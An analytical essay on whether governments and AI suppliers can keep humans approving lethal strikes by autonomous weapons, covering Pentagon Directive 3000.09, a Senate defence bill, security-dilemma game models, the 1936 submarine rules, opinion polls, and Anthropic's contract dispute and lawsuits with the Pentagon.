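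The update must fit a policy under which AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which a person can do without having approved anything in advance. The memorandum's public text doesn't include the words "human judgment", although commanders remain accountable for lawful use. The Pentagon could comply with the order by keeping the old standard or by replacing it with something closer to supervision.

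Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon about the Directive that month (Gallego, 2026). He asked, among other things, how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy might manipulate the weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. The Directive currently addresses that danger through testing against adaptive enemies, which takes time.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

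The command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 is still only a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that sets out the timetable, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command operating in an initial form by 1 October 2027.

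A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's defence bill would permit one for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. But in December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* raised doubts about whether the final bill will support it. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

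Creating the command would not by itself change who must approve a strike. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and adapt them quickly. But a four-star officer in charge of fielding these weapons will have strong influence when the Pentagon next reviews the Directive.

### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

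The first claim depends on which decisions count as critical. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition into an area has made a critical decision, so the official could count that as a human in the loop even though nobody approves the munition's dive onto its target. The second claim is about the technology in use in June 2026, so it doesn't conflict with a doctrine about the future. It is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automation, because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and strikes targets.

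The assurance is nevertheless stronger than anything in the Directive. If the Pentagon meant it as a rule, it could write the same words into the update. Until it does, another official can say something different next month without breaking any rule. American limits on autonomous weapons vary a great deal in how hard they are to change:

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
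| International law | Distinction, proportionality and precaution | No state alone, though a state can leave a treaty |
| Statute | The duty to notify Congress of waivers | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over his veto |
| Presidential memorandum | The June order to update the Directive | The president, by signing another |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, who must then notify Congress |
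| Doctrine | The April targeting procedures | The military's leadership, without publishing the result |
| Assurance | "Always in the loop" | Whoever speaks for the Pentagon that day |

Officials can legally change any rule below statute overnight. In one sentence of the June memorandum, Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. But such rules may also last a long time. The human-judgment standard has been in the Directive since 2012 and remained there through Trump's first term and the revision under Biden.

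Officials can also speed up a review without changing the rules on using a weapon. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he called for lawyers to finish each legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be plenty for a net-throwing drone, but it seems short for a gun that fires by itself near an airport, especially as such a gun, if supervised, may be exempt from the senior review.

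A policy can also weaken when too few people apply it. In a report published on 14 October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how far 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects followed six principles of responsible AI from a 2021 memo. Four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment, KJZZ reported. The division that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

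The auditors reviewed only ten projects. Some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The auditors did not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09, which is a stronger kind of rule than the 2021 memo. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. But if the update turns more of the Directive's requirements into statements of principle, the Pentagon's record with the memo is a reason to expect uneven results.

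### What the Senate committee would put into law

So far, Congress has mostly passed laws requiring the Pentagon to report to it. The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and of changes to the Directive, and it must submit an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These requirements do not prevent the Pentagon from fielding such weapons.

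The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would go further by putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, together with the Directive's review process, so a later secretary could no longer drop the standard on their own. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the effect as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without that judgment.

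The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. That phrase echoes the title of a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. Most of the committee's text comes from another bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

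The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the draft would demand of the weapons:

- Human operators must be able to supervise them, with enough data to do so.
- There must be ways to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
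- The Pentagon's operational test office must check that they work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Engineers could use the record to find a shared software fault before it caused many deaths.

The provision on intervention could be the strictest. The Directive permits a munition that nobody can contact after launch, but an operator has no obvious way to end such a munition's attack. Lawyers might argue that a commander intervenes in advance by setting a time limit after which the munition destroys itself, in which case the provision would change little. If that argument fails, the provision would require something close to a human on the loop for every covered weapon, and jamming that cuts the operator's link would become a legal problem as well as a technical one.

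The record-keeping provision would be hard to meet for a jammed drone that explodes on its target. The army might have to settle for a copy of the drone's software and instructions.

The draft leaves the meaning of "appropriate" flexible. ARI wants a person to approve each strike and to spend a minimum time doing so, but nothing in the Association's account suggests that the draft would require either. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office that would do the checking by two-thirds, so the office could lack the staff to carry out the duty the statute would give it.

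Another bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, *or* engage targets" without further human intervention, whereas the Directive's definition is "select *and* engage". With "or", a drone that recognises tanks by itself would count as autonomous, even if it could never fire without approval. Restrictions based on the bill's definition would apply to most modern guided weapons unless the bill made exceptions.

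The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June, but the full Senate never debated it. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212. The House bill would order updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. LawAI, a legal institute, calls the annual defence bill one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, partly because Congress passes one nearly every year.

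In late November the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a joint text, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported, so it is unsettled whether the autonomy provisions will survive. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The provisions might return in a new bill, because Democrats won both houses in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. A new bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

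### China, Russia, Britain and Austria

China and Russia have explained their positions in papers for the Geneva talks, but these are statements by diplomats and don't show what a Chinese or Russian officer needs permission to do. Both countries publish little about the orders their troops follow.

In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

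1. It is lethal.
2. It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances or targets.
5. It learns by itself and can develop beyond what people expected.

Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because a commander has little use for a machine that he can't stop, that attacks anyone and that changes in ways he can't foresee. If only such weapons count as unacceptable, a ban on them would sound severe but require China to give up almost nothing.

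The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that China bought from Israel, falls outside China's definition of an unacceptable weapon because it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't learn. Yet China also says that an acceptable weapon must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend it at any time, which is hard to reconcile with a munition designed to attack without a link to its operator. Like the Harpy, the weapons most likely to appear on a battlefield fall between China's two categories.

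Russia's diplomats have used a definition that is narrow in another way, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed device, "other than ordnance", that performs its missions without any involvement by an operator. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition may not cover the sort of drone that Ukraine blames for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own form of control, and it considers existing law sufficient. Under that position, Russia could adopt or drop an approval requirement without consulting anyone.

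Britain's policy is closer to that of the United States. In a policy published in 2022, the Ministry of Defence said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement either by supervising the weapon while it operates or by setting its limits beforehand, so a British commander could satisfy the policy without approving each attack. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

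Britain may be loosening its policy in 2026, but the evidence is thin. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news article, mentions in one line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. It leaves open whether a person would still approve the strike. Because the 2022 policy is not a statute, ministers could change it without a vote in Parliament. Britain also preferred a non-binding agreement at Geneva in November, according to the Guardian's account in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

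Austria, one of the states that want binding limits, hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. It favours a treaty that would ban those that people cannot meaningfully control and restrict the rest. Such a treaty wouldn't necessarily require human approval of each strike. A munition that homes in on radars might remain legal if its operators used it only briefly, in a small area without civilians, while a drone that hunted people through a town would probably be illegal. Unlike the American Directive, the treaty would still bind a government that changed its mind, at least until it withdrew.

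## How does rivalry between states weaken the requirement?

A government can change most of its own rules on autonomous weapons without asking anyone, so a requirement for human approval lasts only as long as the government wants it. A common reason for giving it up is fear of a rival. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Approval takes time.
2. A rival whose weapons don't wait for approval might fire sooner.
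3. Neither side can see the settings in the other's software, so neither knows whether the other's weapons wait.
4. Each side therefore prepares for an enemy whose weapons don't wait, which gives the other side more reason to do the same.

In a hypothetical encounter, two armoured vehicles with guided missiles detect each other at the same moment. Each crew needs 5 seconds to aim, and a missile takes 4 seconds to arrive. If an army requires human approval, that adds 6 seconds.

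| Who requires approval | Side A launches | Side B launches | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 11 s | 11 s | Missiles hit both at 15 s |
| Only B | 5 s | Never | A's missile hits B at 9 s |
| Neither | 5 s | 5 s | Missiles hit both at 9 s |

Side A wins the duel by dropping human approval only if side B keeps it. Once both have dropped it, neither has an advantage, and each crew has lost the 6 seconds in which it might have noticed that the other vehicle was an ambulance.

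The rival's approval rule matters here because both crews are racing to make the same decision. It matters much less to a ship under missile attack. Once a missile is launched, the ship's crew has the same time to react whether or not a person approved the launch, so they would want an automatic gun even against an enemy that required human approval for every shot.

A requirement for human approval is harder to verify than older arms control limits. Governments can count each other's ships and bombers, but a drone that waits for approval looks just like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

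Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state does something to make itself safer, other states feel less safe and respond, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Hidden approval settings create a similar difficulty, because a rival can't tell whether an army still requires human approval for lethal attacks.

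### A game with two states

A simple game shows why both sides might drop a rule that both would prefer to keep. Each state chooses without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, higher ones are better, and state A's result comes first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by dropping human approval whatever state B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

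This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses autonomous weapons as an example of it. A defence minister must choose whether to limit strike drones that kill without human confirmation or deploy them faster, while a rival makes the same choice. An AI model wrote the scenario, so it illustrates the theory but isn't evidence of how real ministers behave. The scenario also describes the limits as verifiable, which removes much of the difficulty in step 3.

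The game so far leaves out accidents. Suppose each side that drops approval loses *c* points to accidents, such as attacks on its own troops. Dropping approval then earns 4 − *c* if the rival keeps it and 2 − *c* if the rival drops it, compared with 3 and 1 for keeping it. Dropping is better only while *c* is below 1. If *c* is 0.6, both sides still drop approval, but each ends up with 1.4 instead of 2.

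The advantage of dropping approval alone may also be smaller than the first table assumes. If it earns 3.5 instead of 4, and *c* is 0.7, the choice looks like this:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep approval | 3 | 1 |
| Drop approval | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Each state now does best by matching its rival, so it will keep human approval only if it expects its rival to do the same. With these numbers, it must think the chance of that is more than 60%. Reassurance can therefore save the requirement in this game. In the original game, a reassured state would only see a chance to get ahead by dropping approval.

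Nobody can measure the real payoffs well enough to say which game the states are playing. With the original 4 and the same accident cost, dropping the requirement would be better in both columns, so a modest disagreement about how useful autonomy is can change which game it is. Competition also makes the accident cost harder to know in advance. Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that race dynamics create pressure to deploy AI systems before adequate safety testing.

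### Accidents that happen to somebody else

A government is likely to count accidents that harm its own side more carefully than those that harm foreign civilians, who can't vote it out. In the original game, suppose the harm from accidents totals 1.5, of which 0.5 falls on the state's own soldiers and reputation and 1 falls on foreign civilians. A government that counted all of this harm would keep the approval requirement whatever its rival did, but one that counted only its own 0.5 would drop it.

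A government may risk a disaster that would harm itself if it expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result for a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In his model, a catastrophe harms every player, whoever caused it. When a player compares its options, this harm appears on both sides and cancels out, so making the catastrophe bigger doesn't slow the race.

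The same thing can happen in the two-state game. Say that once either side drops approval, both lose 5 to a war that starts by accident. If B has already dropped it, A gets −4 by keeping approval and −3 by dropping it, so A drops it too. But if B has kept approval, A gets 3 by keeping it and −1 by dropping it. The shared loss doesn't affect A's choice only when A believes that B has already dropped approval, because A then expects to lose the 5 either way.

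Tan's model in effect assumes that belief, because it starts with the race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can hold if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says his result could plausibly apply to autonomous weapons too. However, his model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and a slightly faster drone seldom wins a war by itself.

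One of Tan's remedies is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the player who causes the harm. In the two-state game, this penalty would raise *c*. Courts can impose it on a company much more easily than on a country with a large army.

### Officials who say it depends on the rival

American officials have described their restraint as conditional for at least ten years. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, but that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate to machines and would then have to decide how to compete. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *restoring the asymmetry*, he said in a speech the same year that the Pentagon's work on autonomy was meant to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not replace it.

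The Congressional Research Service reports that senior defence officials have since also said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 likewise cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason the military may need completely autonomous systems.

These statements are good evidence that officials think the way the game describes, but weaker evidence of what they would do. "Develop" doesn't mean "use without approval", and an official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to mention the competition. Other countries could also find the statements either reassuring or threatening. A promise to hold back as long as others do is the right policy in the version of the game where reassurance works. But a Chinese planner who reads that the Americans may need completely autonomous systems could reasonably decide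 that China needs them too.

### Public support when others have the weapons

Voters could punish a government for dropping the approval requirement, but their opposition weakens when they hear that other countries have autonomous weapons. In survey experiments Horowitz published in 2016, Americans who read that foreign countries or armed groups were developing the weapons became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. In a later lecture, he said people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries already have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

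In *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiments gave respondents reasons to like autonomous weapons, such as protecting American troops, but never told them that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Without any added context, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, much as her own earlier survey had suggested. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that he was testing whether context matters, not measuring the public's conscience.

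Carpenter is right that the experiments can't show how people would feel after a full debate. Horowitz's narrower claim is enough for the argument about rivalry, though, and a larger poll supports it. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report how the answers changed:

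| | Support US development | Oppose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of other countries | 39% | 48% |
| If other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% |

The share of people who strongly supported developing AI weapons rose by 13 points to 25% when other countries went first, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). About a third remained opposed even then.

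Fear of an enemy may not be the whole explanation. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for the weapons rose when people learned that rivals *or allies* were developing them. Perhaps a weapon seems more normal once other countries have it. The study also found that foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can apparently support both the weapons and a treaty to limit them. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by the Program for Public Consultation, found that 74% favoured working for a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously.

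Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI overall, possibly because they thought their country would need it for protection. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These are correlations, so they don't show that distrust of Russia made anyone more supportive.

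Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It found no significant difference between support for using autonomous weapons against an aggressive state and support for using them against a terrorist group. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, because participants were told who the enemy was but not whether it had autonomous weapons.

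### The submarine rules of 1936

Submarine warfare tested whether states at war would keep to a restraint that put them at a disadvantage. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. The main naval powers later agreed on rules against this and restated them in a protocol signed in London in November 1936, which Germany also joined. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had brought the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship.

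Obeying these rules was dangerous because the submarine had to surface, where a single gun could sink it, and then wait while people climbed into boats and the radio operator called for help. The attacker gave up time and surprise to protect people who might not be lawful targets, as it does when a weapon must wait for human approval.

Germany began the war in September 1939 with orders for its submarines to follow the rules. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Over the following months, Germany made exceptions for ships that used their radios after being ordered to stop, ships that sailed without lights, and armed ships. By August 1940, it allowed attacks without warning on nearly any ship in a large zone around Britain.

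Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. These were sensible ways to protect the crews, but they made surfacing to give a warning more dangerous for a submarine. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The exchange fits the security dilemma well.

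Fear of falling behind is a weaker explanation for the American decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The US Navy gave the order on 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor and before it could know how Japan would use its own submarines. Japan depended on imports by sea, so sinking merchant ships was useful whatever Japan did. States can break a rule because doing so gives them an advantage, even when they have little fear of falling behind.

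The penalty for breaking the rules was also light. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol but, citing British and American practice, did not base his sentence on those violations.

The comparison has limits. The submarine rules took away surprise in nearly every attack on a merchant ship, whereas a force loses nothing important by waiting for approval when a target will still be there in an hour. The submarine case also differs because a human captain ordered every torpedo. It shows how governments in a long war treated a rule that put them at a serious military disadvantage, which an approval requirement doesn't always do.

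### Reasons to keep approval anyway

Commanders generally want weapons that do what they expect. A drone that might attack its own side's trucks is an immediate problem for the officer who launched it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers whether war pushes armies to deploy AI hastily and finds this plausible but highly conditional, partly because armies may prefer reliable and predictable systems even if they are slower. American planners share some of this caution. According to NDTV, an appendix to the 2026 targeting doctrine warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking".

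Unreliable autonomy may not be an advantage. Suppose drones that don't wait for approval make 10 attacks in an hour, while drones that wait make 8. If 3 of the 10 attacks hit decoys, compared with 1 of the 8, each side destroys 7 real targets, and the faster side has used two extra drones to do it. An enemy who learns what the software recognises can build more decoys. This objection is strong today for targets that are hard to identify, but it weakens as the software improves. A government that is losing a war, or whose drones keep losing their radio links as they do in Ukraine, may still accept a higher rate of mistakes.

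Another objection is that there is no arms race. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, cites an open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race". Scharre disputed the label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that an arms race means unusually fast, competitive growth in weapons and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon in itself. An army that buys better software may simply be modernising, as it did when it bought radios and computers.

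The label matters because the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If armies automate mainly because of each other, as in the duel between the two vehicles, an agreement between them could stop it. If they would automate anyway because missiles are fast and soldiers are expensive, as with the ship's gun, reassurance about the rival would change little.

Scharre's figures predate the Pentagon's declaration that it would become an "AI-first" force, so his point about spending needs rechecking. But he warned that even without an arms race in his strict sense, competition could lead armies to cut corners on testing and could speed up fighting until people lost control of it.

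A government can also build an autonomous weapon but forbid its autonomous use. Many Americans seem to want this. In a survey published by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them but not deploy them. Poison gas is a precedent. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

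Keeping human approval is less risky for a state that holds in reserve the ability to operate its weapons without it. In the game where each side copies the other, a state that kept approval against a rival that had dropped it earned 1. If the state can switch its weapons to operate without approval within days, it might lose only a little in the meantime and earn 1.2. Keeping approval is then the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will keep it, compared with 60% before.

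But the rival can also switch within days, so each side has less reason to trust the other. Violations were easier to detect with gas. Soldiers attacked with gas would have known it at once, and their government could have retaliated, whereas soldiers attacked by drones can't tell whether anyone approved the strike.

### Keeping the rule on paper

Governments can weaken the approval requirement without openly dropping it. In the duel between the two vehicles, a crew that approves in less than 4 seconds can launch before the enemy's missile arrives. An army under pressure is therefore likely to shorten the review before abolishing it.

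Approving targets in batches saves more time. Consider an order that a person must approve every strike, and three ways for one officer to carry it out:

| Practice | Targets approved per hour | Time per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, five minutes each | 12 | 5 minutes |
| One at a time, 30 seconds each | 120 | 30 seconds |
| Lists of 20, two minutes per list | 600 | 6 seconds |

All three comply with the order. An army could move from the first to the last over a year without anyone deciding to end human approval, because each change would look like a small improvement in efficiency. The American doctrine calls for AI to reduce the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Some of that time is spent moving data, which software can do faster without affecting anyone's judgment, but the rest is when somebody thinks about the target.

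Exceptions to the approval rule can also widen gradually. An army might first exempt a vehicle's defence against incoming missiles, then the defence of nearby units, then attacks on the launchers, and finally any target that may soon move. Each step resembles the last, much as Germany's exceptions for radios, lights and guns did in 1939. If half of all strikes eventually count as urgent, half will no longer need human approval.

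Rivalry makes it tempting to weaken the requirement with exceptions, because the government gets most of the speed and can still tell voters and diplomats that a person approves every strike outside the exceptions. That claim may not reassure the rival, which can observe how fast the strikes come but not how carefully anyone reviewed them. A rival that sees 600 strikes in an hour will probably conclude that nobody is checking them properly, and may stop checking its own strikes.

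The text of the rule would stay the same while the requirement weakened. To detect the weakening, legislators would need to know what share of strikes falls under an exception, how long reviews take, and how often reviewers reject a strike.

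## Can the companies that supply the AI insist on human approval?

A government may drop its own requirement for human approval if it fears its rivals, but a company that sells it AI could make human control a condition of the sale. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, insisted on a limited condition of this kind in 2026. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain, and the two sides were still in court in late November.

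### The contract and the demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. While they were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

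In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In his January memo on AI strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The Pentagon sent new contract wording, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns, according to Fortune (2026).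 Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### Not ready, or never?

A supplier can object to autonomous weapons because its product isn't good enough or because it believes no machine should decide to kill. Only the second objection would still apply if the product became good enough.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He came closer to permanently ruling out mass domestic surveillance,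 which he called incompatible with democratic values.

Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be, or who would decide. An engineer might accept one wrongful attack in 10,000 from a machine if soldiers make one in 1,000, but a company whose name is on the product might not. Without a stated threshold, the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether he would ever consider a model reliable enough.

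Anthropic also asked for something weaker than human approval of each strike. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. It is unclear whether this definition covers a weapon that fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy.

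### The Pentagon's reasons

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. If so, the prohibition would not seem to block anything the Pentagon wanted to do. But the Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News.

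There is a good argument against letting suppliers set such conditions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's management. If every supplier of engines, radios and software could set its own rules of war, a commander would have to obey dozens of sets of rules, some of them conflicting. A company could also impose terms that most supporters of human control would dislike, such as a ban on using its software to investigate civilian deaths.

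The Pentagon also feared that Claude might not work when troops needed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A ship with 20 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. However, Lin's order found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

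Michael's other complaint was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that the questioning was a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and that before the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

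The company's best reply to the argument from democracy is that it only declined to supply the AI for autonomous weapons and didn't try to stop the government from building them. Manufacturers often limit what they will sell a product for, and they know its defects better than the buyer. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon can switch freely, the company's condition is more a term of sale than a veto, though this is less true if no other product is as good.

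### The penalty and the courts

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on unrelated business. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

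Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over one statute and in Washington over the other, and got opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of contract terms |
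| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and misapplied a law aimed at sabotage to an open disagreement about a contract. Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The second statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions"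 but thought them irrelevant. Henderson would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

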